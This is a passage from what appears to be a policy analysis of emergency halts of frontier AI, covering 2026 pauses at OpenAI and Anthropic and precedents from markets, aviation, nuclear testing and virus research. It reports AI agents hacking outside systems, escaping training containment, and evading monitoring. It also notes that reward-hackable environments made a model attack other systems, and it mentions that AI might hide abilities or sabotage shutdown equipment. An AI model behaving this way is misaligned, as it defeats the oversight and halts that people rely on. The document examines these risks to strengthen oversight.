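Renewal votes are a compromise, but frequent votes make a halt more likely to end while the danger persists. Suppose the danger lasts two years and each vote to renew has a 90% chance of passing. A halt that needs renewal every quarter has a 43% chance of surviving all eight votes, while one that needs renewal every year has an 81% chance of surviving both. Short terms suit an emergency order against one company, where abuse is the main worry. A pause for alignment research that everyone expects to take years needs longer terms, perhaps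 with a published list of milestones so that legislators vote on progress rather than their general mood about AI.

What developers do during the halt also affects how safely it can end. If they stop training frontier models but keep improving algorithms and installing chips, they build up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, which could lead to very fast growth once the limit ends. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year and the chip supply grew 2.5-fold, the first training run after a year's halt could use up to 7.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the halt, developers would probably have trained intermediate models and learned from their faults. Lifting the limit gradually would restore some of that opportunity. Three successive limits, each allowing about twice as much effective compute as the one before, would allow roughly the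 same total increase and leave time to test each model before anyone trained the next.

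## What happened when AI work was halted in 2026?

Frontier AI work was halted at least four times between June and October 2026. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their own training, and OpenAI paused again in September. All four halts were short and each affected only one company, but they give some evidence of how quickly a developer can stop, what it loses by stopping, and how people decide to start again.

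### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other companies. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Nobody ordered OpenAI to slow down, and it told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

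OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, as did many jobs involving Astra or hacking.

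Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the more secure systems first, so the pause probably delayed them less than other work. The announcement does not mention stopping pre-training.

OpenAI had promised to halt development at the critical level until it had strong safeguards, but it let some Astra training continue where that training met the new security requirements. This may be consistent with the promise, but OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were strong enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

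OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computation used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of the research OpenAI could have done in the meantime. OpenAI also estimates that its ongoing new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If monitored inference made up half the computation in a training run, the run would need about 10% more.

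OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual jobs. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem, so a dangerous job could run for about an hour before anyone stopped it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own post, staff have to pause the job themselves. The rule still has the right default, because staff are expected to pause the job if they are unsure.

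The ability to halt AI work only helps if an alert goes off. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also conceded in its technical report on the July incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

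It is unclear when the largest run went ahead, as OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a start date. The run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sam Altman said Astra had finished training well before its release and that the pause had affected a later, much more capable model (梦晨, *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布*, QbitAI, 2026). The release therefore doesn't show that the pause was over, since a company can evidently release a powerful new model while pausing the training of the next one.

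### OpenAI pauses again

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during a training run that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was broader than the one in August, which had allowed some Astra training to continue. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch had also failed.

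OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, five days after the incident. It planned to resume training once it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

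The September pause is the clearest of these cases, because it had a stated condition for ending and OpenAI learned something useful before it ended. The condition was also fairly easy to meet, since finding and closing gaps in a computer network is much simpler than showing that a model's goals are safe. A pause for alignment research would probably take far longer than six days. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

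### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the post, Anthropic paused reinforcement learning for unreleased models in higher-risk environments (the sets of tasks and graders on which a model practises). It also stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. Nolan described the pause more broadly, reporting that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

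During the pause, Anthropic built a system that monitors for attempts to escape a training environment. The version it uses in evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused because they still needed human review, and others because they needed a better version of the system. Released products stayed available throughout. Anthropic has not said what the pause cost.

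Anthropic had already done something similar in the spring, before any of these incidents. Staff were creating training environments faster than anyone could check them, so in April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments used in production. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and Anthropic reinstated those only after fixing them. In a separate security drive that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer.

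The April freeze looks more like planned pacing than an emergency halt, and some evidence suggests it was worthwhile. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the released models Anthropic tested behaved nearly as badly. So faulty environments can make a model dangerous, and it makes sense to stop and repair them. But some faults remained after the freeze. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the summer's incidents.

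### The Commerce Department's order

In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Fable 5 was unavailable within hours. The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

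The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Using one to bar all foreigners from a commercial AI model was unprecedented.

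The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that it is hard to restrict a service by nationality, and a mistake could have broken the law. Amazon's cloud business also revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the order did not require the company to stop training new ones. The order could still have slowed research, because it barred foreign staff from using the newest models.

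The department lifted the halt in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). After several weeks of talks about preventing misuse, it lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, MeriTalk reported. Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. There is no public figure for what this cost Anthropic. The government did not publish a standard for lifting the order, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar one.

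Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. This complaint implies that the department could stop new releases across the industry with a few similar letters, at least until a court intervened. Anthropic said it would prefer a transparent process set out in law, which several of the bills now in Congress try to create.

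A letter to one company has limited reach, because withdrawing Anthropic's models could not remove the flagged weakness from rival systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that, according to Anthropic, people could already reproduce the weakness in those systems.

### Fast, but one company at a time

The halts differed in what stopped and in how soon the public heard about it:

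| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | How long | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order | Commerce Department | Access to two new models | 19 days for Fable 5 | The same day |
| OpenAI, summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Partly by 7 August, in more detail on 18 August |
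| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | 31 August, when most of it had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | About six days from the announcement | Start on 25 September, restart on 23 October |

A developer can therefore withdraw a model within hours and stop much of its frontier training within days, without any new law or technology, and can restart without obvious lasting damage. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that the US government could halt American AI companies with little preparation. However, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training by choice, and an unwilling company might take much longer to stop.

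They also had unusually good reasons to stop. A model that attacks other companies during training is a legal and commercial problem, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A company would have much less reason to stop a well-behaved model merely because it was speeding up AI research, the danger that most concerned the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to pause training.

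The two summer pauses probably overlapped, but there is no sign that the companies coordinated them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic credited its safeguards with preventing behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Given the dates in its later post, Anthropic had probably paused some of its own training by then. If so, even close observers of the industry could not tell that a leading laboratory had stopped part of its work. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not announce this for three weeks. Any rival that had agreed to pause only while OpenAI was paused would have needed to know the same day.

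Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. OpenAI's September pause partly addresses his concern about controls, since it led to repairs. But the pauses were still ad hoc, because each company chose its own trigger, decided what to stop, and judged for itself when to resume.

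None of these halts lasted long enough to test what happens when investors have to pay for idle chips for months, or when competitors start to catch up. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead over China, a two-week pause would use up only about 6 to 12% of that lead, even if every American developer joined. All four halts were at American companies, and in the week of OpenAI's second pause President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that a global pause can't be achieved without Beijing, and notes that Anthropic's June essay calling for a way to coordinate one never mentions China.

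## How have emergency halts worked in other industries?

Each of the AI halts of 2026 affected one company, and none lasted more than a few weeks. Stock exchanges, aviation authorities and governments have halted whole industries and fields of research, sometimes for years. None of the six cases below closely resembles frontier AI. They are also famous partly because something went wrong, so they can show how halts fail but not how often they do.

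### Stock exchanges practise stopping

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. The next year the industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large fall, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*. One argument for them was that a halt gives brokers time to get new instructions or more money from their clients. *Critical Market Crashes* repeats this argument but notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses.

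Under the current US circuit-breaker rule, stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. A computer checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether to halt trading. The circuit breakers had tripped only once before March 2020, when they tripped four times in eight trading days as Covid-19 spread.

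The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) is the exchanges' own review of those four halts. On 16 March the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. In all four halts, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option. The weak point was the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the same index. Its staff halted trading by hand about a minute late, after hearing of the halt on a conference call, and investors traded some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

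The industry tests the system four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. In 2019, while preparing the first test of how to reopen the day after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had planned different reopening procedures. They agreed on a common one in March 2020. Nobody had ever needed this part of the rule, and faults in it were easy to overlook while everyone was focused on how to halt trading.

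The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm, but its members were exchanges judging their own rule, with advice from large trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading data and reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. The market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, though it closed 12% down on 16 March.

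### A visible threshold can speed up what it should stop

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it, as MIT Sloan recounts. The second time, on 7 January, shares fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. After the break, the fall reached 7% in about another minute of trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

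Part of the explanation may be the "magnet effect". Suppose shares are down 6% and the market closes if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who might need cash that day has a reason to sell now, while they still can. Selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, trading surges as the threshold approaches, and prices swing much more, which makes a halt more likely. Their data support these predictions, though the researchers also find that a circuit breaker can leave investors either better or worse off overall.

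Evidence from limits on individual Chinese shares is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports that offers to sell soared near the lower limit while bids vanished, and interprets this as a magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that trading calmed as prices neared their limits, especially the lower one. The effect therefore seems to depend on the limit's design and who is trading. China's two market-wide thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so a market that had just reopened was already close to the next halt.

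Something similar happened before the 1958 halt in US nuclear weapons testing. President Eisenhower announced in August that tests would stop from the beginning of November. According to *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, a history by Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, the government had already been rushing to finish its tests because it expected a moratorium. It carried out 35 tests in the Pacific that summer and began another series in Nevada in September.

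An AI developer could respond to a published capability threshold in the same way. Suppose a halt would begin when any company's model reached a certain score, and companies could keep the models they had finished by then. Each company would have a reason to complete its largest training run before the halt. Developers would be rushing just as models approached the level that worried people, and would probably spend less time on safety tests.

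The design of a halt can weaken this incentive. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a trigger based on the speed of progress. A company that hurried would then risk triggering the halt before it had finished. A government could also backdate the rule, as tax authorities sometimes do, so that it covered every training run started after the day it was proposed. If there were several limits, they would need to be far enough apart that a developer who had just restarted was not already close to the next.

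### Closing American airspace without a plan

On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared US airspace for the first time. Hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. At 9:26 the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, ordered all aircraft on the ground to stay there and put the order in writing three minutes later, according to AINonline (2007). At about 9:42 the FAA's command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

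When the FAA ordered civilian aircraft to land on September 11, 2001, about 4,300 to 4,900 were flying, depending on the estimate. The FAA's 17,500 controllers landed them without an accident. They sent 120 incoming overseas flights to Canada, according to an early count in AINonline's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). The sky was almost clear of civilian traffic shortly after noon. Airlines began flying again two days later, under new security rules.

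Ben Sliney had no plan for landing every civilian plane over the United States on 11 September 2001, but he could rely on existing systems. Controllers were already talking to most of the pilots, knew where the planes were, and guided thousands of landings every day. Cloud companies' power to cut off a customer is a similar everyday tool for pausing AI development, but no such tool exists for checking foreign data centres.

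The government was much worse at the parts it did not practise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* reports that the FAA and the military's air defence command had no effective way to communicate. They had last needed to work together on a hijacking in 1993, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. Official procedures also assumed that a hijacked plane's pilot would report the hijacking by radio or with a special code.

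On 11 September 2001, the US order for all planes to land came too late for three of the four hijacked planes. The fourth was still in the air, and its hijackers ignored the order. A halt that relies on obedience can fail to stop the people who most need stopping. It can still help, because a plane that keeps flying is much easier to notice once everyone else has landed. An order to shut down all AI data centres would likewise make any that kept running easier to notice.

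### A reactor stays hot after it stops

When a strong earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically within seconds. Sensors detected the shaking, and control rods moved into the cores and stopped the chain reaction. This part of the emergency system worked as designed.

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, the radioactive material left by the chain reaction keeps producing heat, so operators have to keep cooling or replacing the water around it. This heat is roughly 6 to 7% of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour, and about 0.5% after a day. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a full thermal power of 1,380 megawatts, so a day after shutdown it was still producing about 7 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 200 tonnes of water every 24 hours.

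The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators less than an hour later. Without power for cooling, all three cores melted over the next few days. Under Japanese safety guidelines, plant designers did not need to consider a long loss of power, because power was expected to be restored quickly. Operators had trained for emergencies, but not for losing power at several reactors at once, and those at Unit 1 had never used its emergency condenser in a real emergency. The authorities did not declare the reactors stable until December.

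Stopping AI training would also leave hazards behind. Models would still be running for customers, agents might be halfway through tasks, and thieves could still steal the newest model's weights. Companies would have to keep paying for security and monitoring while earning less. A plan for a halt should therefore specify who will run and pay for these systems, especially if the halt lasts long enough for a company to run out of money.

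### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

The closest precedent for halting research is the US government's pause on funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. Two laboratories had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers first agreed to a voluntary moratorium in January 2012. They announced it for 60 days, but it lasted a year.

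The compulsory pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one in which dozens of workers may have been exposed to anthrax. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had federal funding to pause voluntarily. The government didn't need legislation because it was the main funder.

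The 2014 US pause on funding for gain-of-function research initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test vaccines and treatments, which was not the kind of work that had raised alarm. A pause on AI research would similarly catch safety experiments that it wasn't meant to stop.

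In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and a laboratory in Wuhan to modify bat coronaviruses, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The precise numerical limit was of little use because the government relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it.

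The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy for reviewing such research. This took 38 months, while advisers commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and held public meetings. Funding became available again in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals, but only a handful of projects went through that review in its first five years. People continued to argue about which experiments were too dangerous, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension.

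A government can halt a field of research for three years and then restart it, and the halt can lead to a new policy. But this pause affected a few dozen scientists who depended on federal grants, and it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. Frontier AI companies have their own money, and a pause would cost them far more.

### Who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model the day after the second crash. Britain, the European Union and others followed on 12 March, but the US Federal Aviation Administration said that day that it had found no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane on 13 March, hours after Canada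 did, once satellite data showed that the two planes had flown in similar ways before crashing.

The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX and had the best access to Boeing's data, yet it was one of the last major authorities to ground the plane. It wanted evidence connecting the two crashes, whereas other regulators thought two similar crashes in five months were reason enough to stop flights until someone could explain them. A rule set in advance about which side had to prove its case would have settled that argument. The same disagreement would be likely after an AI incident, since the developer's home government would know the most about the model and have the most to lose from stopping it.

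The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but that delay matters less than the four months between the crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year lifetime. It sent pilots instructions on how to respond to the malfunction and knowingly accepted the risk of letting the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came before the software was ready.

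Regulators also let the plane fly again at different times. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and agreed to new pilot training. European regulators followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. The staggered return caused few problems, because airlines could fly other models in the meantime. But if one government lifted an AI pause two years after the others, its developers would fall far behind.

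### Paying to keep an option unused

The United States has tried to keep an expensive ability ready for an emergency that might never come. During the nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958, Eisenhower told the weapons agencies to remain able to test, according to *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history. But budgets shrank, and in January 1960 the Defense Department decided it could no longer justify staying ready to test in the atmosphere or under water within 12 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded 45 devices in two months. The United States began testing underground that September but needed until April 1962 to start a new series in the atmosphere.

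The Senate therefore wanted better protection before it approved the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The military chiefs asked for four safeguards, including the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. This programme prepared the government to restart an activity rather than pause one, but it is still a useful comparison because Congress had to pay every year for an ability it hoped not to use.

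The government wanted to be able to test existing weapons within about two months of a decision, new designs within three, and the effects of explosions on military equipment within six. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, estimated that its share would cost $121.2 million to set up and $20–25 million a year to maintain, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). Those figures would be roughly ten times higher in today's prices, and they exclude the Defense Department's costs.

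The programme planned its first dry run for October 1964, according to New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests*, and held full-scale exercises every year until 1968. Bombers dropped instrument-filled vehicles instead of nuclear weapons, and the 1967 exercise involved 971 people. Between exercises, crews used the programme's flying laboratories to study eclipses and the northern lights, which kept them in practice and produced some useful science. People preparing for an AI halt could similarly stay in practice by inspecting data centres or investigating incidents.

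The programme reached its two-month target in 1965 but did not stay that ready for long. In October 1969 the agencies cut the budget, ended the joint exercises and accepted slower responses, as described in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970). They halved their contractor support, lent buildings to other agencies and stopped maintaining a stockpile of rockets. Planners then expected to need five or six months for the first tests of new designs and 12 to 14 months for some high-altitude tests. The programme ended in 1975, after President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard, according to Sandia.

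According to a Department of Defense history, the military chiefs still rated support for test readiness as adequate for the period from July 1975 to September 1976. Presumably they were applying the new standard, which no longer required a quick response. A government could quietly weaken its readiness for an AI halt in the same way, by keeping the office and the annual report but dropping the drills and the deadline. A required response time, tested each year by people outside the programme, would make this harder to hide.

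The US government maintains some ability to test nuclear weapons underground. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* puts the time needed at 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision. When President Trump said in 2025 that nuclear testing would begin "immediately", as AIP reported, officials had to explain what was possible. A simple test would take six to ten months, according to Exchange Monitor, while a source told CNN that getting useful scientific data would take at least 36 months. Leaders who have never taken part in a drill may not know how long their options now take.

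The United States never resumed atmospheric testing. Nobody knows whether its readiness to do so discouraged the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty, but the promise of readiness helped win the Senate's approval. Governments might likewise find it easier to accept an AI halt if they knew they could restart quickly when a rival cheated. However, the same ability would also let any of them break the halt quickly.

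### What carries over to AI

In all six cases, the thing being stopped, such as a reactor or a virus, did not deliberately resist. Some cases also involved people who could respond to the halt, such as traders and hijackers, and those halts ran into trouble. An AI system might conceal its abilities, copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the equipment meant to stop it. Drills for an AI halt should therefore include a team that tries to defeat the halt, which none of the exercises described here did.

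| Condition | In other industries | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signals | Share prices and earthquakes can trigger a halt automatically. Regulators disagreed for days about the 737 MAX. | Carries over for some incidents, but not for forecasts of risk or most capability tests. |
| One controlling authority | The FAA could clear all US airspace. Nobody could ground the 737 MAX worldwide. | Could carry over within one country, given clear legal powers. Does not carry over between countries. |
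| Physical concentration | A few exchanges handled US share trading, and controllers could already reach most aircraft. | Carries over for large data centres, but not for small ones, copied weights or ideas. |
| Rivals who gain by continuing | Mattered little in share trading or aviation, but a great deal in nuclear testing. | Very strong, so nuclear testing is the best guide. |
| An object that may resist | Absent from all six cases, though people sometimes resisted. | No precedent. A halt that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones. |

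## Could a prepared halt act before a fast takeoff?

US stock exchanges can halt trading about a second after prices fall too far, and air traffic controllers cleared US airspace in under three hours on 11 September 2001. In both cases it was obvious that something was wrong. But the start of a fast takeoff might look like an unusually productive month for one company's researchers. Before a halt took effect, people would have to notice the warning signs, confirm them, decide to stop, give the order, carry it out, and check that everyone had complied.

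### How long each step might take

Anthropic's models provided a real test of the first two steps in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

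METR's staff started work inside Anthropic on 12 August and stayed for just over eleven weeks, during which they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So about four weeks passed before they began work, and twelve more before they published. Anthropic had invited them, and a government without such access might have needed longer.

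The table gives a rough range for each step of a halt within the United States. Figures that have no precedent to draw on are guesses, including most of the upper limits with preparation.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 days to 4 weeks | 30 minutes to 1 week | OpenAI's target for alerts, and the four weeks before METR started work |
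| Confirming | 3 days to 12 weeks | 30 minutes to 2 weeks | OpenAI's rule for checking alerts, the FAA's wait for data on the 737 MAX, and METR's assessment |
| Deciding | 1 to 4 weeks | No time to 3 days | Automatic triggers, and the six days President Kennedy took to announce a blockade of Cuba in 1962 |
| Ordering | 1 day to 2 weeks | Up to 1 day | The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, with extra time for finding a legal basis |
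| Carrying out | Hours to 1 week | Minutes to 3 days | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, and OpenAI's September pause |
| Checking | 10 days to 17 weeks | 1 day to 2 weeks | The deadlines for declaring chips in MIRI's draft treaty |

The first five steps take between two and 23 weeks in total without preparation, and between about an hour and four weeks with it. Checking comes after the stop, so it doesn't delay companies that obey, but a company that cheats can carry on until someone catches it. If every step ran slowly, a prepared halt would take six weeks in all.

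Noticing a problem and confirming it take 16 of the 23 weeks in the slow, unprepared case, so preparation would save the most time by putting evaluators inside the companies before anything goes wrong. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting the auditors now, and deciding in advance what they will be allowed to see. The project also thinks the US could pace its own companies with little preparation, which may be true of the faster steps, ordering a halt and carrying it out.

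### What AI would gain in the meantime

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The growth during a delay is then

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

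Over a six-week delay, tasks would get about 1.3 times as long. If progress were ten times faster, their length would double every 11 days, making them about 14 times as long after six weeks. The faster columns below are illustrations, since nobody has observed progress at those speeds.

| Delay | Pace of late 2026 | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
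| 4 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 14 times |
| 23 weeks | 2.8 times | 21 times | 26,000 times |

At the last figure, public models would go from tasks of about 27 hours to tasks of roughly 350 working years. The measure would presumably have become meaningless long before then, but any plan that needed 23 weeks would also have become useless.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At the present pace, that would mean growth of between 27% and 34% in six weeks. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. If a government set its trigger at a fixed task length, an error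 that size would move the date of the halt by more than four months, which is longer than the whole prepared chain.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October.

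It is simpler to compare the delay with the length of the takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, a six-week delay uses up 8% of the time and a 23-week delay uses 29%, so even a slow halt might come early enough. In a three-month takeoff, six weeks is nearly half the time and 23 weeks is far too long. If the takeoff lasts a month, even a six-week delay is too long.

### The case for a rapid acceleration

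After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, many people came to expect a shorter takeoff. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this doubling requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

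The reasoning goes backwards from the result. A model's capability depends on the amount of compute used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before in order to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

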